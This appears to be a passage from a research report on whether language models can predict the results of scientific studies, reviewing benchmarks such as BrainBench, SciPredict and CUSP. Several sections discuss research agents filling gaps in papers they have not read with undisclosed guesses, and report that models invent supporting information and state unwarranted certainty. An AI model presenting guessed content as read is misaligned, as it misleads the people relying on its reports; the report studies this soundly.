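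*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) described and corrected flaws in the experiment. The earlier models had no marker for the start of a text, so the forward model never predicted the first token and the reversed model never predicted the last. The two models also split the text into different tokens. Their perplexities were therefore not comparable.

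With those errors fixed, direction should in theory make no difference. The probability of a whole text is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, which must be the same in any order. For two words A and B, P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), because both are the probability of the pair. Perplexity depends only on that product and the length of the text. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained 27 new models to test whether this holds in practice. Forward and reversed models came close, with perplexities that correlated above 0.99, although those of the forward models were consistently a little lower. On BrainBench, they found no significant difference between the directions.

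The correction also removed the finding that reversed models agreed less than forward models with human experts about which cases were hard. In the 2024 experiment, the correlation with the experts was 0.05 for reversed models and 0.13 for forward models. In the corrected version, the figures were 0.10 and 0.12, too close to tell apart.

#### Understanding or pattern

The 15 original models largely agreed with each other about which cases were hard, with an average correlation of 0.75 between two models, but the correlation between a model and the human experts was only 0.15. The models may use different information from the experts. The true correlation with the experts is also probably somewhat higher than 0.15, because 171 people gave 1,011 answers to the 200 cases, and about five answers per case give only a rough idea of how hard a case is.

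Together, the checks suggest that the models rely on statistical patterns rather than understanding in the everyday sense. The models learned which results tend to go with which methods and questions, in enough detail that their choices depend on the particular study. A GPT-2 model that can barely hold a conversation does as well as the average neuroscientist, and it does no worse when all its text is reversed. Whether a large enough collection of such patterns counts as understanding depends partly on how the word is defined.

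### Whether the editing gives the answer away

The study's authors wrote the real abstract, and someone else edited it to make the false one. Perplexity reflects every kind of oddity, including clumsy wording and sentences that no longer quite match. A model could therefore do well by detecting the edit, even if it had learned nothing about the brain.

Luo and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 list mistakes it had made in earlier drafts, including edits that contradicted the conclusion, edits that contradicted each other, and changes not carried through the whole abstract. The checkers presumably caught most of these, but they may have missed subtle ones.

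The models did notably worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so clumsy wording within those sentences can't explain their full scores. They may still have noticed mismatches between an altered result and the unaltered text around it, which the single-sentence test can't check because it removes that text. The human experts saw the same abstracts and scored 63.4%, so any such clues can't have been obvious to people.

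The opening of an abstract also leaks the result in a subtler way that no editor could fix, because authors write it after they know the results. They choose which earlier findings to mention and how to pose the question, and an introduction that stresses how little is known about one brain region often leads to a finding about that region. A model that picks up on this is not really forecasting the experiment, because it relies on text that nobody had written before the experiment took place.

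For this reason, BrainBench probably overstates how well the models can predict scientific results. The leak is less of a problem when BrainBench is used as evidence about research agents, because an agent that has only the abstract of a paywalled paper is also working from text written after the results were known, and can pick up the same hints about the rest of the paper.

In a cleaner test, someone would rewrite both versions from scratch so that neither kept the original wording. Wen and colleagues came close to this in their work on AI research, where the two options are separately written summaries with all results removed. They call BrainBench easy by comparison and note that even a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, scores above 80%.

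### Newer models and another field

The models in the original test are at least three years old, and newer ones are hard to score in the same way. Calculating perplexity requires the probability that the model assigns to every token of a supplied text. Luo and colleagues say their results were possible only because they had access to the models' weights, and the companies behind the strongest current models keep those private. Researchers can prompt such a model to pick the real abstract, but that is a different test and may give less reliable judgments. The abstracts have also been public since 2023, so a recent model may well have trained on them, which would make a high score hard to interpret.

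The better approach is to rebuild the test from new papers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*, using 100 journal abstracts published between March and June 2026. They changed the findings, kept the background and methods, and applied the same perplexity rule to several small open models. They also trained one of these models, Ministral 3, further on the wastewater literature and named the result BioWater.

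The table puts the two fields side by side.

| Who chose | Correct | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience: 171 experts | 63.4% | 0.27 |
| Neuroscience: largest GPT-2 trained from scratch | 72% | 0.44 |
| Neuroscience: average of 15 models | 81.4% | 0.63 |
| Neuroscience: Mistral-7B after extra training | 86% | 0.72 |
| Wastewater: 30 experts | about 77% | 0.54 |
| Wastewater: Gemma 4, small version | about 81% | 0.62 |
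| Wastewater: Ministral 3 and BioWater | 88–92% | 0.76–0.84 |

The basic finding also holds in a second field, with models that can run on a single computer. The experts in wastewater treatment did much better than those in the first field, perhaps because the field's results are more predictable or because the false versions were easier to spot. With only 100 cases, Gemma's lead over the experts is too small to mean much, but a lead of 11 points or more is harder to dismiss.

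Xu and colleagues conclude that the small models understand science better than the experts. Their evidence is that the perplexity gap was wider when a model was right than when it was wrong. Clumsy editing of the altered abstracts would produce the same pattern, so the gap isn't enough to establish their conclusion.

### Which of two AI research ideas works better

Wen and colleagues set a harder task in AI research, a field with plenty of numerical results. They took pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two techniques for getting a chatbot to break its rules. A language model wrote a detailed summary of each method without its results. The test-taker then had to say which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests that give each method a score).

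Authors often describe the methods they are trying to beat briefly or unfavorably, which would give away the answer, so the team summarized each competing method from the paper that introduced it. Students then checked the test pairs in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The final test had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model.

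Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that searched for related papers. Other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did about the same. After fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, GPT-4.1 scored 77%. When trained to write out its reasoning first, it scored only 48%, possibly because it learned from its own reasoning, which was not very good.

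#### How changes of mind were scored

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes last. Wen and colleagues therefore asked about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winning idea both times. This is a sensible guard, but it changes what counts as chance:

| Way of answering without any knowledge | Expected score |
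|---|---|
| Always pick the first option | 0% |
| Toss a coin each time | 25% |
| Toss a coin once per pair and stick with that idea | 50% |

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which treats 50% as chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same scoring but puts chance at 25%. After correction for chance, a score of 52% becomes 0.04 if chance is 50% and 0.36 if it is 25%.

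How well GPT-4.1 could pick the real result before fine-tuning depends on how often its answer changed when the options were reordered. If its answer never changed, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. If its answer stayed the same on 70 pairs in 100 and was right on 52 of those, its accuracy on the stable pairs was 74%. "Near chance" may therefore understate its ability. Some of the gain from fine-tuning could also come from learning to ignore the order of the options rather than from judging research better.

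Mule and colleagues' results show how much the order of the two versions can matter. They built 11,488 pairs from public rankings of AI methods. On a set of 705 pairs from outside language processing, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 3.55% before fine-tuning, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have changed its answer with the order almost every time. After fine-tuning, their models gave consistent answers on more than 85% of pairs in the main test, and the best scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

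That 77.1% comes from a test whose ideas date from the same years as the training ideas and are compared on many of the same benchmarks. On the 705 pairs from other areas of AI, the trained versions of Qwen3 scored at most 49%, and GPT-5 about 46%. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best trained version scored 67.5%. Much of the skill seems to transfer, but less than the 77.1% suggests.

#### The comparison with experts

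To compare the fine-tuned system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 difficult pairs about language processing and had five researchers judge each one, spending about nine minutes apiece. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best-performing researcher on each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs (60%), but choosing them after seeing their scores overstates their accuracy.

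A difference of seven pairs suggests that the system is ahead but is too small to establish by how much. The experts' vote was about as accurate as a coin flip, which shows that they found these pairs extremely hard.

The team also tried the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, whose outcomes could not have been available to any model. It chose the real result in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

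#### Shortcuts

Published papers usually report that the new method beat the old one, so a system might score well by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues split the pairs by whether the newer idea had won and found little difference in accuracy between the two groups. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead the system either.

They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as a preference for more mathematical ideas, and kept 289 that they could test. On average the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. Surface features seem to help somewhat, though the cases where they mislead may also be harder for other reasons. The team says they can't rule out that the system relies on features they didn't test.

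One model that Mule and colleagues trained to explain its choices drifted towards very short explanations, such as that one idea was better because it was "more recent", even when neither description gave a date.

#### Abstracts as background

The search tool helped GPT-4.1 when it summarised whole related papers but not when it supplied only their abstracts (53.0% against 38.8%). Wen and colleagues found that abstracts made the model favour the older of the two ideas, and that whole papers reduced this bias. They suggest that abstracts leave out useful details such as direct comparisons with particular competing methods and experiments that remove one component of a method at a time. Abstracts typically report that their own method works, which is little help in judging whether a newer one works better.

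The figures come from 600 pairs and a model that wasn't fine-tuned. They concern papers about related ideas, not the paper whose result the model had to predict, so they don't show that an abstract is useless for guessing what its own paper says.

### An agent has no options to choose from

All of these tests give the model the right answer alongside a single wrong one, whereas a research agent has to produce the statement itself. Suppose a model gives the real result a probability of 2%, the altered result 1%, and spreads the other 97% over results not in the test. It would get the BrainBench question right, but if it had to write the result without being shown the options, it would state the real one about one time in fifty.

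The difficulty of the question also depends on the wrong option. An abstract in which tarvolin does worse than placebo is easy to reject, because few published drug trials end that way. Rejecting it doesn't show whether the model could tell a drop of 5.1 migraine days from one of 4.6, and the size of the drop is what a reader would look up. BrainBench editors mostly reversed or swapped findings, and the instructions to GPT-4 list changing non-significant findings as a mistake. The test therefore reveals little about whether a model can tell that a study found no significant effect.

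BrainBench also tests a different part of the paper from the part a paywall hides. The model uses the background and methods to identify the main findings in the abstract. An agent stopped by a paywall usually has those findings already and is missing the subgroup results, the dropouts and the details of the analysis. Knowing the main result should make some of these easier to guess, though the infliximab trial shows that it can also mislead.

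The agent's job is easier in one way than a BrainBench test-taker's, because the agent can stay vague, as with the dropout rate, and leave out anything it has no good guess about. A test-taker has to choose one version of every abstract, even when it has no idea which is right. Luo and colleagues suggest that future systems should generate a range of possible results and estimate how likely each one is. That would be closer to what an agent does when it fills a gap, although an agent's report normally leaves out the probabilities.

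## Predicting outcomes from a description of the experiment

Researchers wrote the BrainBench abstracts after they knew their results. In a stricter test, the model sees only a description of what the researchers planned or did, and must predict the outcome. Since 2024, several groups have built such tests in fields from survey research to chemistry. Scores range from worse than a coin toss to as good as pooled human forecasts, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

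### Simulated survey participants

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts, such as two versions of a news story, and compare the groups' answers to the same questions. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses 70 of these experiments, which measured 469 effects in nationally representative American samples totaling 119,330 participants. All 70 were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. This makes it harder to drop a disappointing outcome later, so the results are probably less one-sided than those of ordinary published studies.

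The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, together with the texts and questions from an experiment, and had it estimate how those people would respond rather than asking it what the studies had found. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers in two groups.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't be the main explanation. Prominent open-weight models also did well.

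The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real sizes.

### A high correlation with the wrong sizes

To see how both findings can be true, suppose researchers test four messages meant to raise support for a new bus line and measure that support on a 100-point scale.

| Message | Real effect (points) | Predicted effect | Half the prediction |
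|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 3 |

To get the correlation, take each number's distance from the average of its column. For the real effects, the distances are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and for the predictions they are −3, −3, 2 and 4. Multiply the two distances for each message and add up the products, which gives 6 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 19. The squared distances add up to 10 for the real effects and 38 for the predictions. Then

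correlation = 19 / √(10 × 38) = 0.97

The correlation is nearly perfect, at 0.97, even though the predictions are on average twice as large as the actual results. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the numbers, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged and bring each prediction within half a point of the actual result.

A campaign can use such predictions without correction to pick the best message, but they would badly mislead someone who wants to know how much a message changed people's minds in a particular study. Ashokkumar and colleagues could measure the exaggeration because they had 469 real effects to compare with. An agent guessing the size of an effect in a paper it hasn't read has no such comparison, and its reader has even less information.

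The team also tested 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy compares the effects of many treatments on the same outcome. The correlations were lower for these studies but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One possible reason they were lower is that treatments aimed at the same outcome have effects of similar size, which are harder to rank. In the example above, the predictions separate C and D from A and B, but not A from B.

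Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. This suggests that the model and the people made partly different mistakes, as the models and neuroscientists did on BrainBench. He also reports some differences between demographic groups, with more accurate predictions for white and Republican samples, so a guess about a subgroup may be less reliable than one about everybody.

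These results apply only partly to research agents. GPT-4 had the wording that participants saw, which abstracts seldom include, and it simulated the experiment many times instead of filling in one sentence.

### Asking for the result directly

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts to predict the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. All three figures come from a single study.

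*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. A field experiment tests a treatment in ordinary life, such as giving some families housing vouchers and then tracking their employment. Claude 3 Opus extracted the set-up and conclusions from each paper, then wrote two false versions of every conclusion, one with the direction reversed and one that typically said there was no relationship. GPT-4o was given the set-up and all three versions, and picked the true one 78% of the time when told to reason first.

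Random guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time, so 78% accuracy gives a chance-corrected score of 0.67. That score is probably generous. If nearly all the true conclusions report some effect, a model can rule out "no relationship" every time and guess between the other two. It would then be right about half the time without using any economics, and against a 50% baseline the score falls to 0.56.

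Chen and colleagues asked each question 20 times. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A user who asked again and looked for disagreement would catch few of the consistently wrong guesses. Across these two groups, the model was right on about 80% of the conclusions, hardly more than its 78% overall.

GPT-4o may have memorized some of the results it predicted correctly. Chen and colleagues argue against this, noting that accuracy was higher for papers published in 2024, after the model's training data ended, than for papers from any other year. However, economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so the findings of a 2024 paper may already have been in the training data.

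#### Forecasts from preregistrations

Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) dealt with this problem more thoroughly. She searched for 2026 papers with publicly registered plans and excluded any whose results had appeared earlier in a talk, a companion paper or the press. The models had no web access, and she asked them to report any result they recalled. They reported no memories of the papers she kept but did recall some results from those she had excluded.

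Her models read the plan and had to forecast each effect as a number instead of choosing an option. She converted the forecasts and results into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely an outcome varies between people. If exam marks have an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points.

Half the forecasts by GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, were within 0.053 SD of the published effect, across 862 questions from 21 papers. Most effects in such studies are small, so a crude guess also comes close. Predicting the average effect of the other papers every time gave a median error of 0.082 SD.

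The squared errors allow a comparison similar to the chance-corrected score. Squaring gives large misses more weight. The average was 0.0213 for Astra, 0.0348 for always predicting the other papers' average, and 0.0400 for always predicting zero. So

1 − 0.0213 / 0.0348 = 0.39

which means that Astra removed 39% of the error left by the better of the two crude guesses. No forecaster could remove all of it, because each published effect contains some random error from the people who happened to take part. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract that part, the share rises to 55%.

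The twofold exaggeration is also mostly gone. For the three newest models, the slope of real effects against forecasts was 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would mean the forecasts were the right size on average. The slope in the bus example is 0.5. Newer models may explain the difference, but Vivalt also used different experiments and asked the models for the effect itself instead of having them simulate participants.

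Her sample favours studies that are easy to forecast. Her procedure drew 14,103 questions from 39 plans, but most had no clearly matching result in the paper, and only 1,459 questions from 36 papers passed all the checks. She chose studies with detailed plans, and longer plans tended to produce better forecasts. An abstract is much shorter than any of these plans, but it usually gives the main result.

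### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

Scores are much lower in the natural sciences. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts turned papers published after March 2025 into 405 prediction tasks, half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. In each task, the model reads a description of the experimental set-up and what the researchers measured, then predicts the outcome. Creating the tasks took 7,380 expert hours, or about 18 per task.

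Without web search, the 15 models tested got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. A separate group of human experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, got about 20% right on questions in their own subfields.

These figures look terrible beside the 78% for field experiments, but SciPredict mixes three kinds of question:

- **Multiple choice** (40% of tasks) offers three or four outcomes.
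- **Free-form** (32%) asks for a written prediction. Another language model marks it right or wrong, using criteria that experts wrote for that question.
- **Numerical** (28%) asks for a value, which counts as correct if it falls within a range that experts judged acceptable.

Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on free-form questions, and lowest on numerical ones. Free-form questions don't give the model a list of options. Numerical questions also require a quantity, so a correct account of the mechanism gets no credit if the number is outside the accepted range.

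The mixture of question types also leaves the overall score without a proper chance level, because random guessing isn't defined for written explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, random guessing would get 25% to 33% right. If written explanations count as zero, that comes to 10% to 13% of the whole test, and the weakest model's 14% is barely better.

#### Background knowledge

The experts also listed facts from earlier research that should help with each prediction. Adding these to the description raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, and by 1.2 to 5.8 points depending on the model. Even facts that a model could already supply when asked directly contributed to this gain, since nearly all the models did worse when Sehwag and colleagues left out those facts.

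Models usually predicted less accurately when asked to write their own background first than when given no background. Adding the model-written text to the experts' list rarely helped. The models apparently failed to select relevant knowledge and sometimes generated text that led them to wrong predictions. A research agent that supplements a sparse abstract with general knowledge of the field runs a similar risk.

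A language model used to classify the wrong answers found invented supporting information in 54% of them on average, and unwarranted certainty in 44%. These figures are rough because one answer could get several labels and the model may have misclassified some answers.

### Confidence

A low hit rate would matter less if predictors could identify which of their guesses were good. Sehwag and colleagues therefore had models and experts rate each question's feasibility from 1 to 5, meaning how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment.

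The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. Their overall accuracy was only about 20%, so the most predictable group must have made up at most about a fifth of the questions.

The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Their ratings of confidence and difficulty were no more useful. The models were more accurate on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, but their own ratings didn't identify these easier questions.

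This seems to contradict BrainBench, where every model was more accurate when the perplexity gap between the two abstracts was larger. But the perplexity gap comes directly from the model's word probabilities, whereas a SciPredict rating is generated text. A model can produce a "4" because confident answers are common in its training data, even if its probabilities are spread over many outcomes.

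Sehwag and colleagues relied on stated ratings partly because the probability of single words is a poor measure of whether a whole claim is true. Open questions make this worse because a model can split its probability among many wordings of the same answer. The problem mostly disappears when the choice is between two fixed abstracts that differ in a few places.

Stated confidence is sometimes useful. Vivalt asked her models for a range that should contain the published effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it in 75% to 83% of cases. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, the figure was 65%. Wider ranges also went with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the effect was to predict. Confidence may have been more informative here because she asked for a range in real units rather than a mark out of five, because her models were mostly newer,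 or because economics is easier to judge.

### Whether an advance will happen

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CUSP, a test based on 4,760 scientific advances reported between January 2024 and March 2026. Software turned each advance into up to four kinds of question: whether it would happen by a given date, which technical approach would achieve it, how the model would go about it, and when it would appear. The results below are for advances reported after each model's training data ended.

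One of the advances concerns painkillers that act on the same receptor as morphine. Two experimental compounds strengthened the pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. When asked whether a method would show this by December 2025, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "no", explaining that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. It then answered "yes" to a false, altered version of the claim.

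The six models scored between 45% and 53% on these yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. Wu and colleagues note that always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The same models scored between 43% and 79% when choosing the right technical approach from four options, where chance is 25%. GPT-5.4 scored highest on that task but got only 49% on the yes-or-no questions.

The poor yes-or-no scores are weak evidence of how well models can guess what a study found. If tarvolin were in CUSP, the question might be whether a trial will show by next December that the drug beats placebo. A forecaster would have to consider whether the trial will get funding, finish on time and appear in a journal by then. For questions like that, GPT-5.4 is sensible to argue that any very specific finding is unlikely to appear by a given date. But an agent looking at the abstract of a published trial already knows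 that the trial took place. The two tasks overlap, because some false claims in CUSP are altered findings, and rejecting them takes some idea of the likely result.

The technical-approach questions are closer to guessing the contents of a paper from its title. The model sees the researchers' goal and has to pick how they reached it from a list of options. The results also show how much the list helps. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, another model graded their proposals from 0 to 10. GPT-5.4 got the best overall grade, 5.0, but only 3.3 for how well its proposals matched what the researchers did.

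Newer models' guesses have improved more in detail than in accuracy. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the grade for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the grade for matching the real approach rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Detail is therefore weak evidence that an agent has read its source.

Remembering the advances seems to have made little difference to accuracy. The four models with questions from both before and after their training cutoffs were only three to six points less accurate on the later technical-approach questions. On a sample of 500 advances, Wu and colleagues let the models search the web for material published before their training cutoffs. This improved the predictions but didn't remove the weaknesses.

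All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by 5 to 36 months on average. An agent that guessed a publication date would therefore tend to guess too late, but it seldom needs to guess, because even a paywalled page shows the date.

### Newer models on AI experiments

The newest models in SciPredict and CUSP were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Two later tests in AI research used more recent ones.

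Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight data-science contests, then ran the changed programs. Half the changes were meant to improve a program's score and half to worsen it, but many did the opposite. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing program, its score and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes and Kimi K3, the weakest, for 69%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Many changes barely affected the score, so their direction was partly luck, and accuracy rose when the researchers left those out.

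The sizes were harder to predict. R², the share of the variation in the actual sizes that a straight-line relationship with the predicted sizes accounts for, was 0.49 for Opus 5.5, 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. When a score rose by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of about 1.2. This alone doesn't show a mistake, because any sensible forecaster who is unsure will stay closer to zero than the most extreme results. The line that estimates Opus 5.5's predictions from the real changes has a slope of 0.61. We can also fit a line that estimates the real changes from the predictions. The two slopes multiply to R², which is 0.49 here, so the second slope is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of 1 unit, the real rise was about 0.8 on average, so its guesses were slightly too large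 for a reader who starts from the prediction.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how seeing the results of similar experiments affects a model's predictions. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would improve an AI system. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and real gains, averaged 0.51 across five research settings without records of earlier experiments and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In a separate comparison, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

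In one setting, 13 models attempted the same task. The weakest model with the records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.62). Telling a model to reason for longer helped far less than giving it the records.

The gain is much larger than the three points that background knowledge added in SciPredict, though the two tests use different scales. It is probably larger because these records contain measured results from almost the same experiment, while SciPredict's background knowledge was general facts. This suggests that a research agent that has read a dozen similar migraine trials should guess the missing details of the tarvolin trial much better than one that has read none. Better searching could therefore make an agent's undisclosed inferences more accurate even if it reads no more of the papers it cites.

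### Why there is no single hit rate

The table puts these results beside some from earlier sections. The last column is blank where the chance level is undefined.

| Task | Information given | Chance level | Hit rate | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the real neuroscience abstract (BrainBench, average of 15 models) | Background, methods and two versions of the results | 50% | 81.4% | 0.63 |
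| Pick the better of two AI methods (Wen and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-4.1) | Summaries of both methods | 25% or 50%, depending on how consistently the model answers | 77% | 0.69 or 0.54 |
| Say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020 model) | The question only | 33% | 51.5% (average recall) | 0.27 |
| Pick the true conclusion of a field experiment (Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o) | Set-up and three conclusions | 33% | 78% | 0.67 |
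| Say whether a change improves a program (Bansal and colleagues, five models) | Program, its score and the change | 50% | 69–82% | 0.38 to 0.64 |
| Pick the technical approach behind an advance (CUSP, six models) | The goal and four approaches | 25% | 43–79% | 0.25 to 0.72 |
| Say whether an advance will happen (CUSP, six models) | A claim and a date | 50% | 45–53% | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| Predict a laboratory result (SciPredict, 15 models) | Set-up and measurements, with options for 40% of tasks | Undefined | 14–26% | |
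| Predict a laboratory result (SciPredict, human experts) | The same | Undefined | About 20% | |
| Forecast the size of an effect (Vivalt, GPT-6 Astra) | The study's registered plan | Undefined | Depends on the margin allowed | |

Correcting for chance makes the rows easier to compare, but they still don't measure the same skill. The correction doesn't account for how tempting the wrong options are. The rows also differ in their subjects, the amount of information given, and the models tested, which range from a small 2020 model to some of the strongest of late 2026.

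The hit rate for numerical predictions depends on the margin of error allowed, as it did for tarvolin's dropout rate. Half of Astra's forecasts fell within 0.053 SD of the published effect, so its hit rate is 50% at that margin and lower at a smaller one.

A research agent's report mixes different kinds of guess, in proportions the agent determines. Suppose an agent is right on 80% of its guesses about the direction of a result and 20% of its guesses about exact values. If a report contains 90 guesses about direction and 10 about exact values, 74% of them will be correct. With 50 of each, only 50% will be correct, although the agent's accuracy on each kind is unchanged.

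## Where guesses fail: surprising, null and contested results

An average hit rate doesn't show which guesses were wrong. The errors probably aren't spread randomly across studies, which would make some guessed sentences in a report more likely to be wrong than others. A predictor that learned from published papers should do worst on results those papers gave it little reason to expect.

### Three kinds of difficult result

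A null result is a study's failure to find a statistically significant effect. It doesn't prove that no effect exists, because a small trial can easily miss a real benefit.

A surprising result is one that well-informed people would have thought unlikely if they had known the study's question and methods but not its outcome. Surprise has to be measured against people's expectations, because if it were measured against a model's predictions, the model would do badly on surprising results by definition.

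A contested result concerns a question on which studies disagree, or on which the evidence is too weak for experts to draw a conclusion.

A result can have any mixture of these properties, as some invented findings about tarvolin show:

| Finding | Null | Surprising | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvolin has no effect on patients' hearing | Yes | No | No |
| It works best in patients whom earlier drugs had failed, and three later trials agree | No | Yes | No |
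| It helps teenagers, a question on which two earlier trials found a benefit and two did not | No | No | Yes |
| It does no better than placebo in a large trial, after two small trials had found a benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A predictor that picks the most likely outcome is wrong whenever a less likely one happens, so surprising results are hard for it to predict. If a model has learned the same expectations as the experts, it will tend to be wrong about the same studies.

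Null results are hard to guess because journals publish too few of them. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts a replication rate of 36% from an assumed success rate of 92% and gets a gap of 0.56. The figure is rough, since a failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false.

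Chauhan and Lee both argue that models trained on such a literature will predict success too often. This is a serious problem when a model forecasts new experiments, but it matters less when an agent guesses what a published paper reports, because the paper and the training data passed through the same filter. The agent's guesses are more likely to be wrong for the few published papers that report failure, and for findings that escape the filter, such as secondary outcomes and the results of registered reports. Chauhan also cites evidence that negative findings are less likely to appear in titles, abstracts and keywords, so an agent that has only the abstract will often have to guess them.

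Contested questions limit how accurate a guess can be. If 60% of the studies on a question found an effect and 40% didn't, someone who knows only that split can guess a given study's result correctly at most 60% of the time. A model may not know the split. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Many experiments and review articles treated it as real before a large replication across many laboratories found little support for it. An agent whose search returned only the earlier papers would see consistent support for the idea.

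### Surprising results

For *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhen Zhang and James Evans calculated the perplexity of more than two million papers' abstracts with open models. They used only papers published soon after each model's training data ended. They then compared ordinary papers with papers that people had singled out, either in year-end lists of breakthroughs or in a survey of 11 scientists. These are the averages for one model, Llama-3-8B:

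| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Unsurprising" papers named by the 11 scientists | 9.14 |
| Ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
| *Physics World*'s top 10 breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*'s "fascinating findings" of 2024 | 12.19 |
| Papers cited in *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| "Surprising" papers named by the 11 scientists | 13.20 |

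The model's perplexity was about nine for ordinary articles and about twelve for the papers in *Nature*'s list, equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely words at each step. The lists contain only a few dozen papers, but the difference appeared with every model tested. The retracted papers had about the same perplexity as the celebrated ones, so high perplexity doesn't indicate that a paper is right.

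The results suggest that many papers scientists find surprising also have abstracts with high perplexity for language models. This overlap doesn't show how often models predict findings correctly, because nobody asked the models to predict any. An abstract's perplexity depends mostly on its topic, methods and vocabulary, and very little on its finding.

If one word carried the result in a 300-token abstract, and its probability fell from 50% to 1% with nothing else changed, the perplexity would rise by only 1.3% (a factor of 50^(1/300)), from 9.15 to 9.27. Perplexity for the papers in *Nature*'s list is 34% above the ordinary average, so most of that gap must come from other parts of the text. In the abstract that Zhang and Evans use to illustrate their method, one highly unexpected phrase is "distortions-sensitive", which describes a type of analysis, not a finding.

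Zhang and Evans checked whether perplexity merely reflects phrasing, and found that replacing words with synonyms changed an abstract's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. But an unfamiliar topic stays unfamiliar when the wording changes. A model could find a whole abstract unexpected and still prefer the real result to an altered one, since both versions in a BrainBench question share the same unfamiliar background. A surprising result in an abstract on a familiar topic may also change its perplexity very little. Zhang and Evans accept that their measure may miss surprises that are mainly empirical or methodological.

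SciPredict comes closer to measuring how often models correctly predict surprising results. Its models did better on outcomes that experts had rated as predictable. However, an outcome that is hard to predict is not necessarily surprising.

In Vivalt's economics forecasts, too, most guesses were close and a minority were far off. GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 SD, nearly twice its median error, and Vivalt found that a few outlier papers drove the average squared error. Those papers might not have surprised experts, because very large effects leave any forecaster more room for error.

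#### Novel data in 2024

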